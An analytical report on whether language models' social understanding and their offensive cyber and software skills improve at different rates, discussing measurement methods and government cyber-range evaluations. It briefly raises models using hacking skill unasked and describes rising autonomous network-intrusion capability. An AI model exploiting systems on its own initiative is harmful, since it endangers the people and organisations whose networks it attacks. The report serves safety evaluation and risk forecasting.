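# Do social understanding and dangerous technical capabilities scale at different rates in language models?

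## What is being compared

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Within a few years, these models have gone from chatting to writing software, finding security flaws and working for long stretches with little supervision. They also have to deal with people, who leave some of what they mean unsaid and sometimes ask for the wrong thing. Researchers disagree about whether the models' ability to deal with people is improving as fast as their technical skill.

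This report compares two groups of abilities. The first consists of technical skills that could do serious harm if someone misused them or if a model used them unasked. The main ones are *offensive cyber capability*, which is skill at finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems, and the software engineering it depends on. The second is *social understanding*, the ability to work out what people believe, want and intend, and what they need when they have not fully said it. Strategic skills such as negotiation and deception draw on both groups, so they do not fit cleanly into either.

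### How models get their abilities

Developers build a model in stages. They start with a neural network, which consists of layers of simple, connected calculating units, and during *pretraining* they feed it a vast body of text, such as web pages, books and video transcripts. The network assigns a probability to every word that might come next. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, an essay on how these systems work and fail, gives the example "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he", after which "deserved" should get a high probability and "grapes" a tiny one. After each prediction, a separate program adjusts the strengths of the connections to make the word that actually followed more likely.

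Researchers disagree about whether this teaches a network anything about people. The essay quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who says that a network learning to predict text also learns about people, including "their hopes, dreams, and motivations". Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote in 2022 that no amount of training on language alone would bring a system near human intelligence.

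Pretraining produces a model that continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. *Post-training* makes it useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers, and developers reward the kind that people prefer. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a program checks the answers by running the model's code against tests or comparing its answer to a maths problem with the known solution. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), described this as the major new training stage of 2025. He noted that models trained this way begin to break problems into intermediate steps, which looks to humans like reasoning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts, also attributes recent gains increasingly to post-training and to extra computing when the model is used.

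Automatic marking matters a good deal in this comparison. A developer can test a repair to a program in seconds, as often as they like, but a guess about what a hesitant customer wants is much harder to mark.

Breaking into a computer network or building a large program takes many steps. For such work, developers run the model as an *agent*, in a loop with tools such as a web browser and a command line, so that it can take a step, observe the result and choose the next one. To compare models or agents, researchers use a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule.

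Benchmarks become less useful for comparing models as the models improve. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) reports that scores on MMLU, an exam-style test of knowledge, rose from 43.9% in 2020 to 86.4% in 2023 and 91.8% in late 2024, above the estimated 89.8% for human experts. By then the strong models scored so close together that the test barely separated them, a condition researchers call *saturation*.

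### Two meanings of "scale"

"Scale" can mean that an ability increases with model size or the computing power used in training, or that the best available models get better at it from year to year.

*Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) examines how performance on the false-belief test, a classic of child psychology, changes with model size. In a typical version, a character puts an object away, someone moves it while she is out, and the reader has to say where she will look for it. Larger models did better on these stories but worse on matching true-belief stories, in which the character's belief is correct. Adults also find the true-belief stories slightly harder, but the gap was much larger in the models. One possible explanation is that larger models had learned the usual answer to this famous test.

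*From BERT to Frontier Agents* gives a technical example of scaling over calendar time. It uses results on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models repair real faults in published software. Between October 2024 and July 2026, the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) grew about 5.8-fold a year. At that pace, a success rate of 50% would rise to about 85% in a year. The estimate is based on 14 results, some of which the developers themselves reported.

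Improvement over calendar time has many causes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the computing power behind the largest training runs had grown about fivefold a year, while better methods cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of two to six a year. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these influences in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. Using about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026, they estimated the top scores attainable on six benchmarks for a given amount of pretraining compute, then checked whether the curve for older models still held for newer ones. It held on four benchmarks, with an error below 2%. In mathematical reasoning the curve kept shifting upward, so later models could reach higher scores with the same pretraining compute.

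That result matters for comparing social and technical skill. If post-training improves one but not the other, the gap between them will grow from year to year, but it may not show up in a study that compares small and large models released around the same time.

Both senses of "scale" refer to how fast models improve, not how good they are today. Models may score much lower on social tests than on coding tests and still be improving equally fast on both. In public arguments, people often shift from claims about current ability to claims about rates of improvement without noticing.

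### Where the strategic skills belong

*Strategic capability* is skill at reaching goals against or through other agents, as in negotiation, persuasion, deception and games. Official documents classify it in incompatible ways. The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for developers of advanced AI lists capabilities that may be sources of large-scale risk. It groups offensive cyber skill with the capabilities "to manipulate, persuade, or deceive" and to plan and strategise over long periods.

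*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind taxonomy of ten mental faculties, puts negotiation, deception and persuasion under social cognition, alongside *theory of mind*. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and use them to predict behaviour. The paper adds that deception and persuasion could count as harmful depending on the context.

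A model that becomes more persuasive has gained a dangerous capability by the Code's list and a social one by DeepMind's. Counting strategic tests only as measures of dangerous capability would therefore leave part of social understanding on the wrong side of the comparison. Strategic skills need their own trend line for this reason, and because they can diverge from social understanding. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, links strategic reasoning in humans to theory of mind, which lets people anticipate reactions before they act. It concludes that language models cooperate readily but coordinate poorly, and that neither greater size nor the standard reasoning methods reliably improve their social strategic behaviour.

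### One request, three layers

People who ask whether AI has a "reliable grasp of human intentions" usually treat three abilities as one: inferring mental states, inferring what a user needs, and acting on that knowledge. A case from *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a benchmark built around such requests, shows how they differ. An online shop's checkout keeps timing out, and the owner asks a coding agent to add a module that retries the payment. The request logs show that when a payment times out, the shop has usually charged the customer already, and only the confirmation is missing. If the agent does exactly what the owner asked, the shop will charge people twice.

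*Inferring mental states* means working out what the owner believes. She wrongly thinks that a timeout is a failed payment. This has the same structure as the false-belief test, because her request makes sense only given her mistaken belief.

*Inferring what the user needs*, or *intent inference*, means working out what a task actually requires from its context and an incomplete or mistaken instruction. The owner needs each order charged exactly once. Asking her may not help because she doesn't know the question arises, so the agent has to read the logs. Such gaps are common. Liu and colleagues studied 100 real sessions between users and coding agents and found that 56% of the opening instructions left out something the work later turned out to need.

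*Acting on that knowledge* means delivering software that checks for an earlier charge before trying again, or at least telling the owner about the problem before customers find it. An agent could infer everything correctly and still ship a module that follows the instruction literally, because its training rewarded that. This layer is partly about what a model tends to do, and the EU's Code lists "misalignment with human intent" among a model's propensities, separately from its capabilities.

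Test results give some reason to keep the layers apart. *LUDIUS* (2026) is a benchmark of everyday interactions between people and AI-controlled robots. Handling ambiguous instructions was among leading models' three best skills, which had average pass rates between 87.8% and 88.8%. Theory of mind ranked fourteenth of fifteen skills, at 66.1%. This gap is surprising because interpreting a vague request seems to require inferring what the speaker is thinking. Perhaps models can often rely on convention, since most people who say "it's cold in here" want the window shut. The theory-of-mind items may also have been harder, which pass rates cannot rule out.

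*SocialArena* (2026) used people's free-form criticisms of models' social behaviour. The criticisms most often concerned how the models reasoned about what to do, and the paper concludes that the bottleneck is acting rather than understanding. But people can see a model's conduct more easily than its inferences, so they may also criticise its conduct more.

*PerSo* (2026), a study of persuasion, reports that models that understood people better usually also behaved better, but the two abilities grew by different amounts with size. In Google's Gemma family, going from the small to the large model raised the behaviour score by 10.5 percentage points and the average score across the measures of understanding by about 8.4. A gap of about two points between different tasks is small. It is more informative that some model variants ranked differently on the two tasks.

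### Three possible answers

One answer is that technical skill is improving faster than social understanding because of how models are trained. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, expects AI to become much smarter at tasks whose results are easy to check. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* reports a similar view from Karpathy, who says the best coding models are good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, among other things. The company Scale AI, in the abstract of its talk *New Frontier of AI*, contrasts rapid gains in maths and code with limited progress in strategic decision-making.

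Some direct evidence also comes from *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), which compared models trained to reason with ordinary counterparts, such as DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. Reasoning training, which brings large gains in maths and code, generally brought none in theory of mind. But the reasoning models improved dramatically when the researchers removed the multiple-choice options from one test, so part of the shortfall came from the format.

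The training argument also has a weakness, because some intent inference is verifiable and developers could train for it. For example, a program can check whether the shop charged a customer once or twice.

The opposing answer is that the two rise together, since both come from the same pretraining on text that people wrote, largely about people. The research group Epoch AI compared scores on individual benchmarks with its overall index of capability and found a median correlation of 0.90, with a range from 0.46 to 0.96. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI found one large component behind the scores and a second of borderline significance. The larger one is a *general capability factor*, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation between models.

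These correlations deserve less weight than their size suggests. The index is built from the same benchmarks, and, as Epoch AI points out in *Benchmark scores are well correlated*, models that are years apart differ on almost any task. Two abilities can therefore correlate just because both improved over time, as shoe size and vocabulary do among children of different ages.

Models also don't always do worse than people on social tests. In *NICE* (2026), a test of social intelligence, models' rankings of possible responses agreed with experts' rankings better than ordinary people's did, averaging 0.751 against 0.704. That counts against the idea that models are socially inept across the board, but a result from one point in time doesn't show how fast they are improving. The Yale Review's essay stresses the opposite pattern, a *jagged profile*, in which skill at one task doesn't predict skill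 at similar tasks the way it often would in a person.

Existing measures may also be unable to show whether the two abilities scale at different rates. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that a claim about speed needs a scale on which equal steps mean equal gains in ability, and that benchmark scores do not provide one. The scores may rank models correctly and still be useless for showing that one ability grew twice as fast as another.

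*Construct validity*, or how far a test measures the ability it is named after, is a separate difficulty. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a method that treats capabilities as hidden quantities and estimates them from the pattern of test scores. In one case, it estimates three components across 77 models. Such components predict scores better than model size or computing power does, but naming them still requires interpretation, and a component labelled "reasoning" may be something else. Burnell and colleagues report large gaps in the available tests of social cognition, so there is less evidence to work with on the social side. This answer concerns the evidence, so it could hold whichever of the other two answers is true of the models.

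The EU's Code asks its signatories to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk any of their models has reached. A forecaster with a good trend for coding and a poor one for social understanding needs to know whether the coding trend can stand in for the social one. Whether the two abilities scale together also affects which dangers to expect, since a model that can break into systems but misreads its instructions will fail differently from one that can break in and understands its instructions.

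## How rates of progress on different abilities can be put on one scale

Suppose that over two years the best models' success rate on a hacking test rises from 70% to 95%, while their success rate on a test of social understanding rises from 50% to 85%. Social understanding improves faster in percentage points (35 against 25), but hacking improves faster in *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the odds of success (2.1 against 1.7). Which ability "scales faster" can therefore depend on the measure, and researchers use five main ones.

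### Raw scores and log-odds

The simplest measure is the raw score, the share of tasks a model gets right. It needs only a benchmark and is easy to read, but it measures progress poorly, especially near the top and bottom of its range. Near the top, saturation makes progress seem to slow down, whatever is happening to the underlying ability. Near the bottom, progress may not show up at all. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that OpenAI's early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, although GPT-2 was much more capable. Between the two ends, the number of points a model gains by improving depends on how many tasks of the relevant difficulty the test's designers happened to include.

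Log-odds have no ceiling. For a success rate p, the formula is

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

so 50% becomes 0, 73% becomes 1, 88% becomes 2 and 99% becomes 4.6. Going from 95% to 99% counts for more than going from 50% to 73%, which makes sense if what matters is how often the model fails. The price is instability near the ends. On a test of 200 questions, one more correct answer adds 0.02 log-odds in the middle of the range and 0.7 when it takes a model from 198 to 199.

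One unit of log-odds can also represent different amounts of ability on different tests. If the tasks on a test are about equally hard, a slightly better model will suddenly pass most of them and its log-odds will jump. If the tasks range from trivial to nearly impossible, the same improvement will barely raise them. Comparing a coding test with a social test therefore requires estimating how sensitive each test is to changes in ability.

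### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, proposed human working time as a common unit. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured in human expert time, that it is predicted to complete with a stated probability, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 software and research tasks that take people between one second and 30 hours. One three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script, and one eight-hour task is to speed up a program that tests trading strategies.

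Skilled professionals made more than 800 timed attempts, and the researchers took the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. For a minority of tasks they had to estimate it. Each model then tried each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted a curve to the results:

chance of success = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and h is the model's 50% horizon. The logistic function σ converts log-odds into a probability. The slope β is how much the log-odds of success fall each time the task length doubles.

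METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* gives an average slope of about 0.6 for these software tasks. With that slope, a model with a one-hour horizon completes half of one-hour tasks, 35% of two-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is about 12 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon, which fits the four- to sixfold gap that Kwa and colleagues found. Plotting the horizons of successive models against their release dates gives a *doubling time*, the calendar time it takes for the best models' horizon to double.

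The method works only where tasks that take people longer are also harder for models. METR considers a slope below 0.25 too weak for a horizon to mean much. On video questions, for example, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% correctly for videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that decline gives a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, which reflects the weak link between length and difficulty more than the model's skill at understanding video. Social understanding may have the same problem, because a person needs only seconds to notice that a colleague missed the first half of a meeting, even if noticing it is hard for a model.

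Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, show how much the slope can affect the estimated doubling time. Experienced workers judged models' answers to more than 6,000 kinds of text-based work task. The log-odds of an acceptable answer fell by only 0.27 for each tenfold increase in task length, or about 0.08 per doubling. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, success on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from roughly 60% to 70%, a gain of 0.44 log-odds. Dividing that gain by 0.08 gives between five and six doublings of task length, or one every 2.7 months. With METR's slope of 0.6 per doubling, the same gain would be less than one doubling, and the doubling time would be about 20 months. For this reason, Mertens and colleagues prefer to report how the success rate changes.

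Their data also allow a rough comparison between technical and social work. The slope was 0.29 per tenfold increase for computing and mathematical jobs and 0.24 for community and social service, a difference well within the margin of error. Newer models improved by broadly similar amounts across most job families. This is modest evidence that the abilities rise together. But the researchers put all the relevant information into each prompt, so the tasks did little to test whether a model could work out what someone had left unsaid.

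Even within software, equal steps on the time scale may not be equal steps in difficulty. METR assumed that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models and let the data determine the shape of the curve. Their curve was almost flat between about 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere, and it predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than a straight line did. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. If a social horizon were on a flat part of its curve while the software horizon was on a steep part, social ability would seem to be improving faster, relative to software ability, than it really was.

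Estimates of how long tasks take people are another source of error. For models from 2024, Kwa and colleagues obtained a doubling time of 143 days on their own tasks and about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to published software, though both are meant to measure software skill. The results differ possibly because the people who annotated SWE-bench underestimated how long its easier repairs take. Since two tests of the same ability can give rates that differ twofold, a twofold difference between a software test and a social test would be weak evidence that the abilities themselves improve at different rates.

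### Converting a belief-tracking score

Given the slope, β, the time-horizon formula can convert a gain on almost any test into doublings of the time horizon. For tasks of a fixed length, the rise in the log-odds of success equals β times the number of doublings. The following conversion is only an illustration.

*FANToM* (2023) tests how well models track who knows what in conversations that people join and leave. Its strict "All" score requires correct answers to five kinds of question about the same piece of information. GPT-4 scored 12.3% in the original test, and GPT-5.5 scored 67.4% in a 2026 rerun on a sample of the conversations. The original test used versions of GPT-4 from March and June 2023, and GPT-5.5 came out on April 23, 2026 (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT‑5.5*, 2026), so the gap is about 37 or 34 months, depending on the GPT-4 version.

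The score rose from −1.96 to 0.73 in log-odds, a gain of 2.69. Dividing that gain by a slope of 0.6 gives about 4.5 doublings. Dividing it by 0.3, a slope METR would still accept as meaningful, gives about 9.

| Assumed slope (log-odds per doubling) | Doublings in 34 months | Months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.7 | 12.6 |
| 0.6 | 4.5 | 7.6 |
| 0.3 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| 0.08 | 33.6 | 1.0 |

METR's software horizon doubled about every four months from 2024. Belief tracking improved about half as fast as software if the slope is 0.6, and slightly faster than software if it is 0.3. Nobody has measured the slope for this test, so either ability could have improved faster. The method breaks down in the last row, which uses the slope from the workers' ratings. With that slope, a horizon that began at one minute would now be more than 10,000 years.

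The gain of 2.69 log-odds is uncertain because it depends on the marking rule. If a model's five answers were independent, an "All" score of 12.3% would mean getting 66% of individual questions right, and 67.4% would mean getting 92% right. The gain would then be only 1.85 log-odds. Real answers to related questions are not independent, but the calculation shows that stricter or looser marking can change the apparent rate of progress by a third. The rerun also used a different grader from the original.

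Progress on the two tests can also be compared in log-odds, without using human time. The belief-tracking score rose by about 0.95 log-odds a year. The odds of success on SWE-bench Verified grew 5.8-fold a year, a rise of 1.76 log-odds. Software ability would be improving nearly twice as fast if one unit of log-odds represented the same amount of ability on both tests, but the scores don't establish that it does.

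### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Educational testers have long faced a similar problem, because students sit exams of different difficulty. Their solution, *item response theory*, estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together, from the pattern of results. The time-horizon formula is a close relative that uses human time in place of an estimated difficulty. The Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's overall index of capability, applies the theory to whole benchmarks:

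score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Ho and colleagues, who developed the method, fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. No benchmark had to cover every model, because models tested on several benchmarks linked those benchmarks together. The fit used neither release dates nor computing power, so it showed capability rising over time without assuming that it would.

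The slope α measures how sensitive a benchmark's score is to changes in ability, which log-odds alone do not. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives an example of two equally difficult benchmarks, WeirdML with a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI with a slope of 0.21. Going from 20% to 80% is a gain of 2.77 log-odds on either benchmark, but it takes about 35 index points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

The zero and the unit of the index are conventions, because the predicted scores stay the same if we double every C and D and halve every α, or if we add the same number to every C and D. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale with an easy test called WinoGrande, which put GPT-5 at about 2.65. Epoch AI now fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

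Anchoring the scale to two models does no harm within one index, but it rules out comparing two abilities by their point gains on separate indexes. If a researcher built one index from coding tests and another from social tests, and anchored both to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, coding and social understanding would each have risen by exactly 20 points between those models, by definition.

Putting all the tests into a single index has a different drawback. Because the formula gives each model only one C, it cannot distinguish an ability that is improving slowly from a test whose scores respond weakly to improvement, and the comparison depends on telling these apart. If social skill were improving slowly, scores on the social tests would rise slowly as C rose, and the fit would give those tests a shallow slope. But a social test whose questions ranged widely in difficulty would also get a shallow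 slope.

Differences between predicted and actual scores can still be informative. Ho and colleagues found that several Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a benchmark that involves images. They read this as weak evidence that developers optimise for different abilities. Similarly, if successive models fell further below the index's predictions on a social test, that would suggest social understanding was lagging, provided the test's slope had been set using other data.

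The scale also depends on which benchmarks are included. Ho and colleagues think their set leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence. Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the scale as linear, so going from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as going from 140 to 150, but says that other things people care about may not be linear in index points. When the index was launched, about five points corresponded to one doubling of METR's time horizon, but both measures are largely technical, so this doesn't show how index points relate to social skill.

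### Distance from human performance

Another approach uses the spread of human scores as the unit. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, start with a z-score for each task:

z = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation

They cut off z-scores above 3 or below −3 so that one very large strength cannot dominate the result. Their *jaggedness index*, J, is the standard deviation of a model's z-scores across the tasks. J is zero when the model's standing relative to people is the same on every task, and it grows as the scores become more uneven.

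Their worked example has two tasks: AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles.

| | Human average (standard deviation) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 score | 6.24 (3.5) | 13.20 | 14.25 |
| AIME 2025 z-score | | 1.99 | 2.29 |
| ARC-AGI-1 score | 64.2% (22.8) | 41% | 75% |
| ARC-AGI-1 z-score | | −1.02 | 0.47 |
| Average z-score | | 0.49 | 1.38 |
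| Jaggedness index J | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

By this measure, the newer model is better overall and less jagged. Morris and colleagues offer the figures only to illustrate the method, but they also show its limits. AIME has 15 questions, so even a perfect score would give a z-score of just 2.50. Gemini 2.5 Pro was already at 1.99, so it had little room to improve in mathematics but much more in visual reasoning. With a perfect AIME score and its puzzle score unchanged, Gemini 3 Pro would still have had a J of about 1.0. Much of the apparent smoothing was therefore inevitable once the puzzle score rose.

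The two human groups also differ, because the mathematics baseline comes from experts. Morris and colleagues think an average of ordinary adults suits some purposes and a sample of experts suits others, such as judging coding skill for cybersecurity. If a profile compared a model's hacking with that of professionals and its social understanding with that of the general public, the results would partly reflect that choice of groups.

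Tests that nearly everyone passes make progress in social understanding especially hard to measure on this scale. Suppose people average 95% on a simple test of beliefs, with a standard deviation of 2 points. A model that improves from 60% to 85% goes from 17.5 standard deviations below the human average to 5 below. The cut-off at −3 turns both results into −3, which hides the large improvement. Without the cut-off, the unit is so small that social understanding would appear to be improving very quickly.

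### Whether capability comes in equal steps

In August 2026, Gregory Lewis argued that benchmark scores rank models without measuring the distances between them, and that the same is true of more elaborate measures of capability. He said none of these measures has true intervals like those of the Celsius scale, where one degree is the same amount of warming at any temperature.

A test score reflects the skill the test measures, and that skill is in turn related to the broader ability people care about. Even if both relationships are loose, scores can still rank people by ability, so someone who does better on a maths test is probably better at maths. But the gaps between scores match the gaps in ability only if both relationships are close to exact. Running speed makes a footballer better, to use one of Lewis's examples, but the difference between two players' sprint times is not a sensible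 measure of how much better one is at football.

He thinks more sophisticated statistics do not remove the difficulty. The distances between models in Epoch AI's index come from the logistic curve that the method assumes for every benchmark. If each benchmark could have a rising curve of a different shape, the scores would still rank the models but would no longer determine how far apart they are.

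Time horizons have a true zero and meaningful ratios, but Lewis doubts that equal increases in hours represent equal increases in capability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to the horizon, that single update would be a bigger advance than all the progress from the beginning of computing up to Opus 4.5. Using the logarithm of the horizon avoids this odd result, but it also turns an exponential trend into a straight line, and the choice of a logarithm needs justification.

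*How to game the METR plot*, a post from December 2025, supports part of this. It recovered METR's exponential trend from the models' overall accuracy alone, by assuming a slope of 0.7 for all of them. A METR employee replied that the trend did not depend on the logistic curve, since other curves produced it too. According to the employee, the trend arises because task lengths are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale and raw scores rise at a roughly steady rate. Lewis adds a possible reason for the spread. The time people need may itself grow exponentially with difficulty, in which case the exponential trend would partly reflect how long people take.

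Lewis also points out that researchers design new benchmarks to separate the current models. Many of the tests introduced since 2024 cover mathematics, coding and reasoning, which are the strengths of models trained to reason, and they separate models more sharply than older tests did. Both the Epoch index and the time horizon show progress speeding up in 2024, and Lewis suspects that changes in the tests explain at least part of this. If he is right, the agreement between the two measures is weaker evidence of a real speedup than it seems, and changes in the tests have had more opportunity to steepen technical trends than social ones.

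Some claims about speed are still possible under this argument. Lewis himself accepts that people can roughly rank distances as well as positions. For example, he says the gap in how democratic countries are is larger between the United States and North Korea than between Iceland and the United States. By the same reasoning, a very large difference between two rates of progress could be credible even when a twofold difference is not.

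### Comparisons that need only order

One of the most important comparisons, which ability reaches human level first, does not require a scale with equal steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro was well above the human average in the mathematics example, while the newer GPT-5.5 was below the human score of 87.5% on *FANToM*. Mathematics therefore passed its human reference point before belief tracking did, whichever slope is used. However, the order can depend on which people are tested. *FANToM* took its human score from graduate students in computer science, who may not represent people in general.

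Calendar time has equal intervals, so researchers can also measure a lag in months. Suppose social understanding reached the level of the weakest quarter of adults one year after coding did, and the level of the average adult three years after coding did. The lag would have grown from one year to three, whatever scales the two tests used. This method requires comparable groups of people for both abilities and tests that cover the whole human range, but researchers don't need to convert points on one test into points on the other.

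Differences in direction are just as robust, because stretching the scale cannot turn a fall, such as the one larger models showed on true-belief stories, into a rise. A difference is also robust if a training method improves coding but leaves a social score unchanged, as long as the social test could still have shown improvement.

Researchers can also compare abilities within one task. For example, the owner of the online shop might ask an agent for a module that retries failed payments. In one version of the request she says that no order may be charged twice, and in the other she leaves the agent to discover this from the logs. The programming and marking are identical, so a difference in success comes from the missing information. If successive models passed nearly all the explicit versions but made no progress on the others, intent inference would be lagging behind software skill on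 that kind of task. Nguyen and Fithian recommend something similar for METR's data. They suggest plotting the chance of success on tasks of a fixed length over time, alongside the horizons.

Even here, whether a gap has grown or shrunk is open to dispute, because the answer can depend on the scale. If success on the explicit version rose from 70% to 95% while success on the other version rose from 50% to 85%, the gap would shrink from 20 percentage points to 10, but in log-odds it would grow from 0.85 to 1.21.

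## Progress in hacking and software engineering

Trends are clearer in hacking and software engineering than in the other abilities compared here, because a program can usually check the result and tasks can be measured by how long they take people. Estimates agree that the length of task the best models can complete doubles every few months, but agree much less on how long those tasks are now. Since the spring of 2026, several of the main tests have also been too easy to measure the leading models well.

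### The trend in hacking

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked models' hacking skill since 2023. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes the trend by applying the time-horizon method to a "narrow suite" of self-contained exercises in finding and exploiting weaknesses. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. The longest task takes a person about 12 hours.

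AISI uses the 80% horizon, which is stricter than the usual 50%. It also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the words and parts of words that a model reads and writes. Under these conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes.

In November 2025 AISI estimated the doubling time at 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when the first models trained to reason came out. That estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any single model is left out. The November estimate was based on fewer models, so the drop from 8 to 4.7 months may reflect both faster progress and better measurement.

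Two models that AISI tested in spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did far better than either trend predicted. The suite has six tasks that take experts eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once AISI lifted the token limit. AISI could not tell whether these results reflected a faster trend or a single jump. The suite cannot settle this, because a model that never fails the longest tasks might have a time horizon of two days or two months.

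Lyptus Research, an Australian nonprofit, has made a separate estimate from 291 tasks. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the horizon grew from 30 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about three hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex in early 2026. It doubled every 9.8 months over the whole period and every 5.7 months since 2024. The human times draw on a study with ten professional security practitioners, according to *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering* by Sean Peters, the group's founder.

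The choice of method affects the measured time horizon much more than its growth rate. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) describes an earlier version of this work, in which Peters ran single-shot tests on five benchmarks in June 2025. Those tests gave a doubling time of about 5 months, close to the later figure, but the best models' 50% horizon was only 6 minutes. Projecting the later study's trend back to June 2025 gives a horizon of a little over an hour, about ten times as long.

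### Attacks on simulated networks

A real intrusion takes many different steps, and an attacker who fails at one has to find another way. To test whether models can do this, AISI builds *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that a model has to work through by itself. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a small company with about 20 machines and has 32 steps. Another, "Cooling Tower", imitates an industrial control system and has seven steps.

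AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps on the company network, while Claude Opus 4.6, released eighteen months later, completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau.

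The best single run completed 22 steps, or 69% of the total. AISI estimated that an expert would need about 6 hours for those steps and 14 hours for the whole range, so the run covered only 43% of the work. Counting steps therefore overstated the models' progress. Mythos Preview still became the first model to complete the range within months, in April 2026, and a newer version did so in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts.

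AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberate way in. On 1 December 2026, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, AISI reported that these two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the counts as 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, never solved it. AISI had spent five months building the range and expected it to stay difficult for some time.

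A success rate that goes from 0% to 100% can't be used to calculate a rate of progress, because the log-odds are infinite at both ends. The models can still be compared by cost. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per success was about $168, 61% less than GPT-6 Astra's $429.

Zero Energy was easier than a real company network in some respects. A configuration mistake gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI intended, as if they already had a foothold. Nobody was watching the network or responding to the attack, and AISI switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. The network was also smaller than most, so the models had less to navigate but fewer ways in. Thesis9 reports that AISI still calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because a model that passes a test every time might also pass a harder one.

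Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, found a large improvement between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* groups the challenges by difficulty:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% | 2.3 |
| Medium | 15% | 30% | 0.9 |
| Hard | 17% | 39% | 1.1 |
| Elite | 0% | 0% | none measurable |

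The rate of improvement between the same two models on the same set of challenges varies by more than a factor of two depending on the difficulty level. This is another reason to give little weight to a twofold difference between a hacking test and a social test. GPT-5.6 Sol also did no better on the easy challenges than on the hard ones. Unless that is due to the small sample, the difficulty labels hardly predicted how well the model would do.

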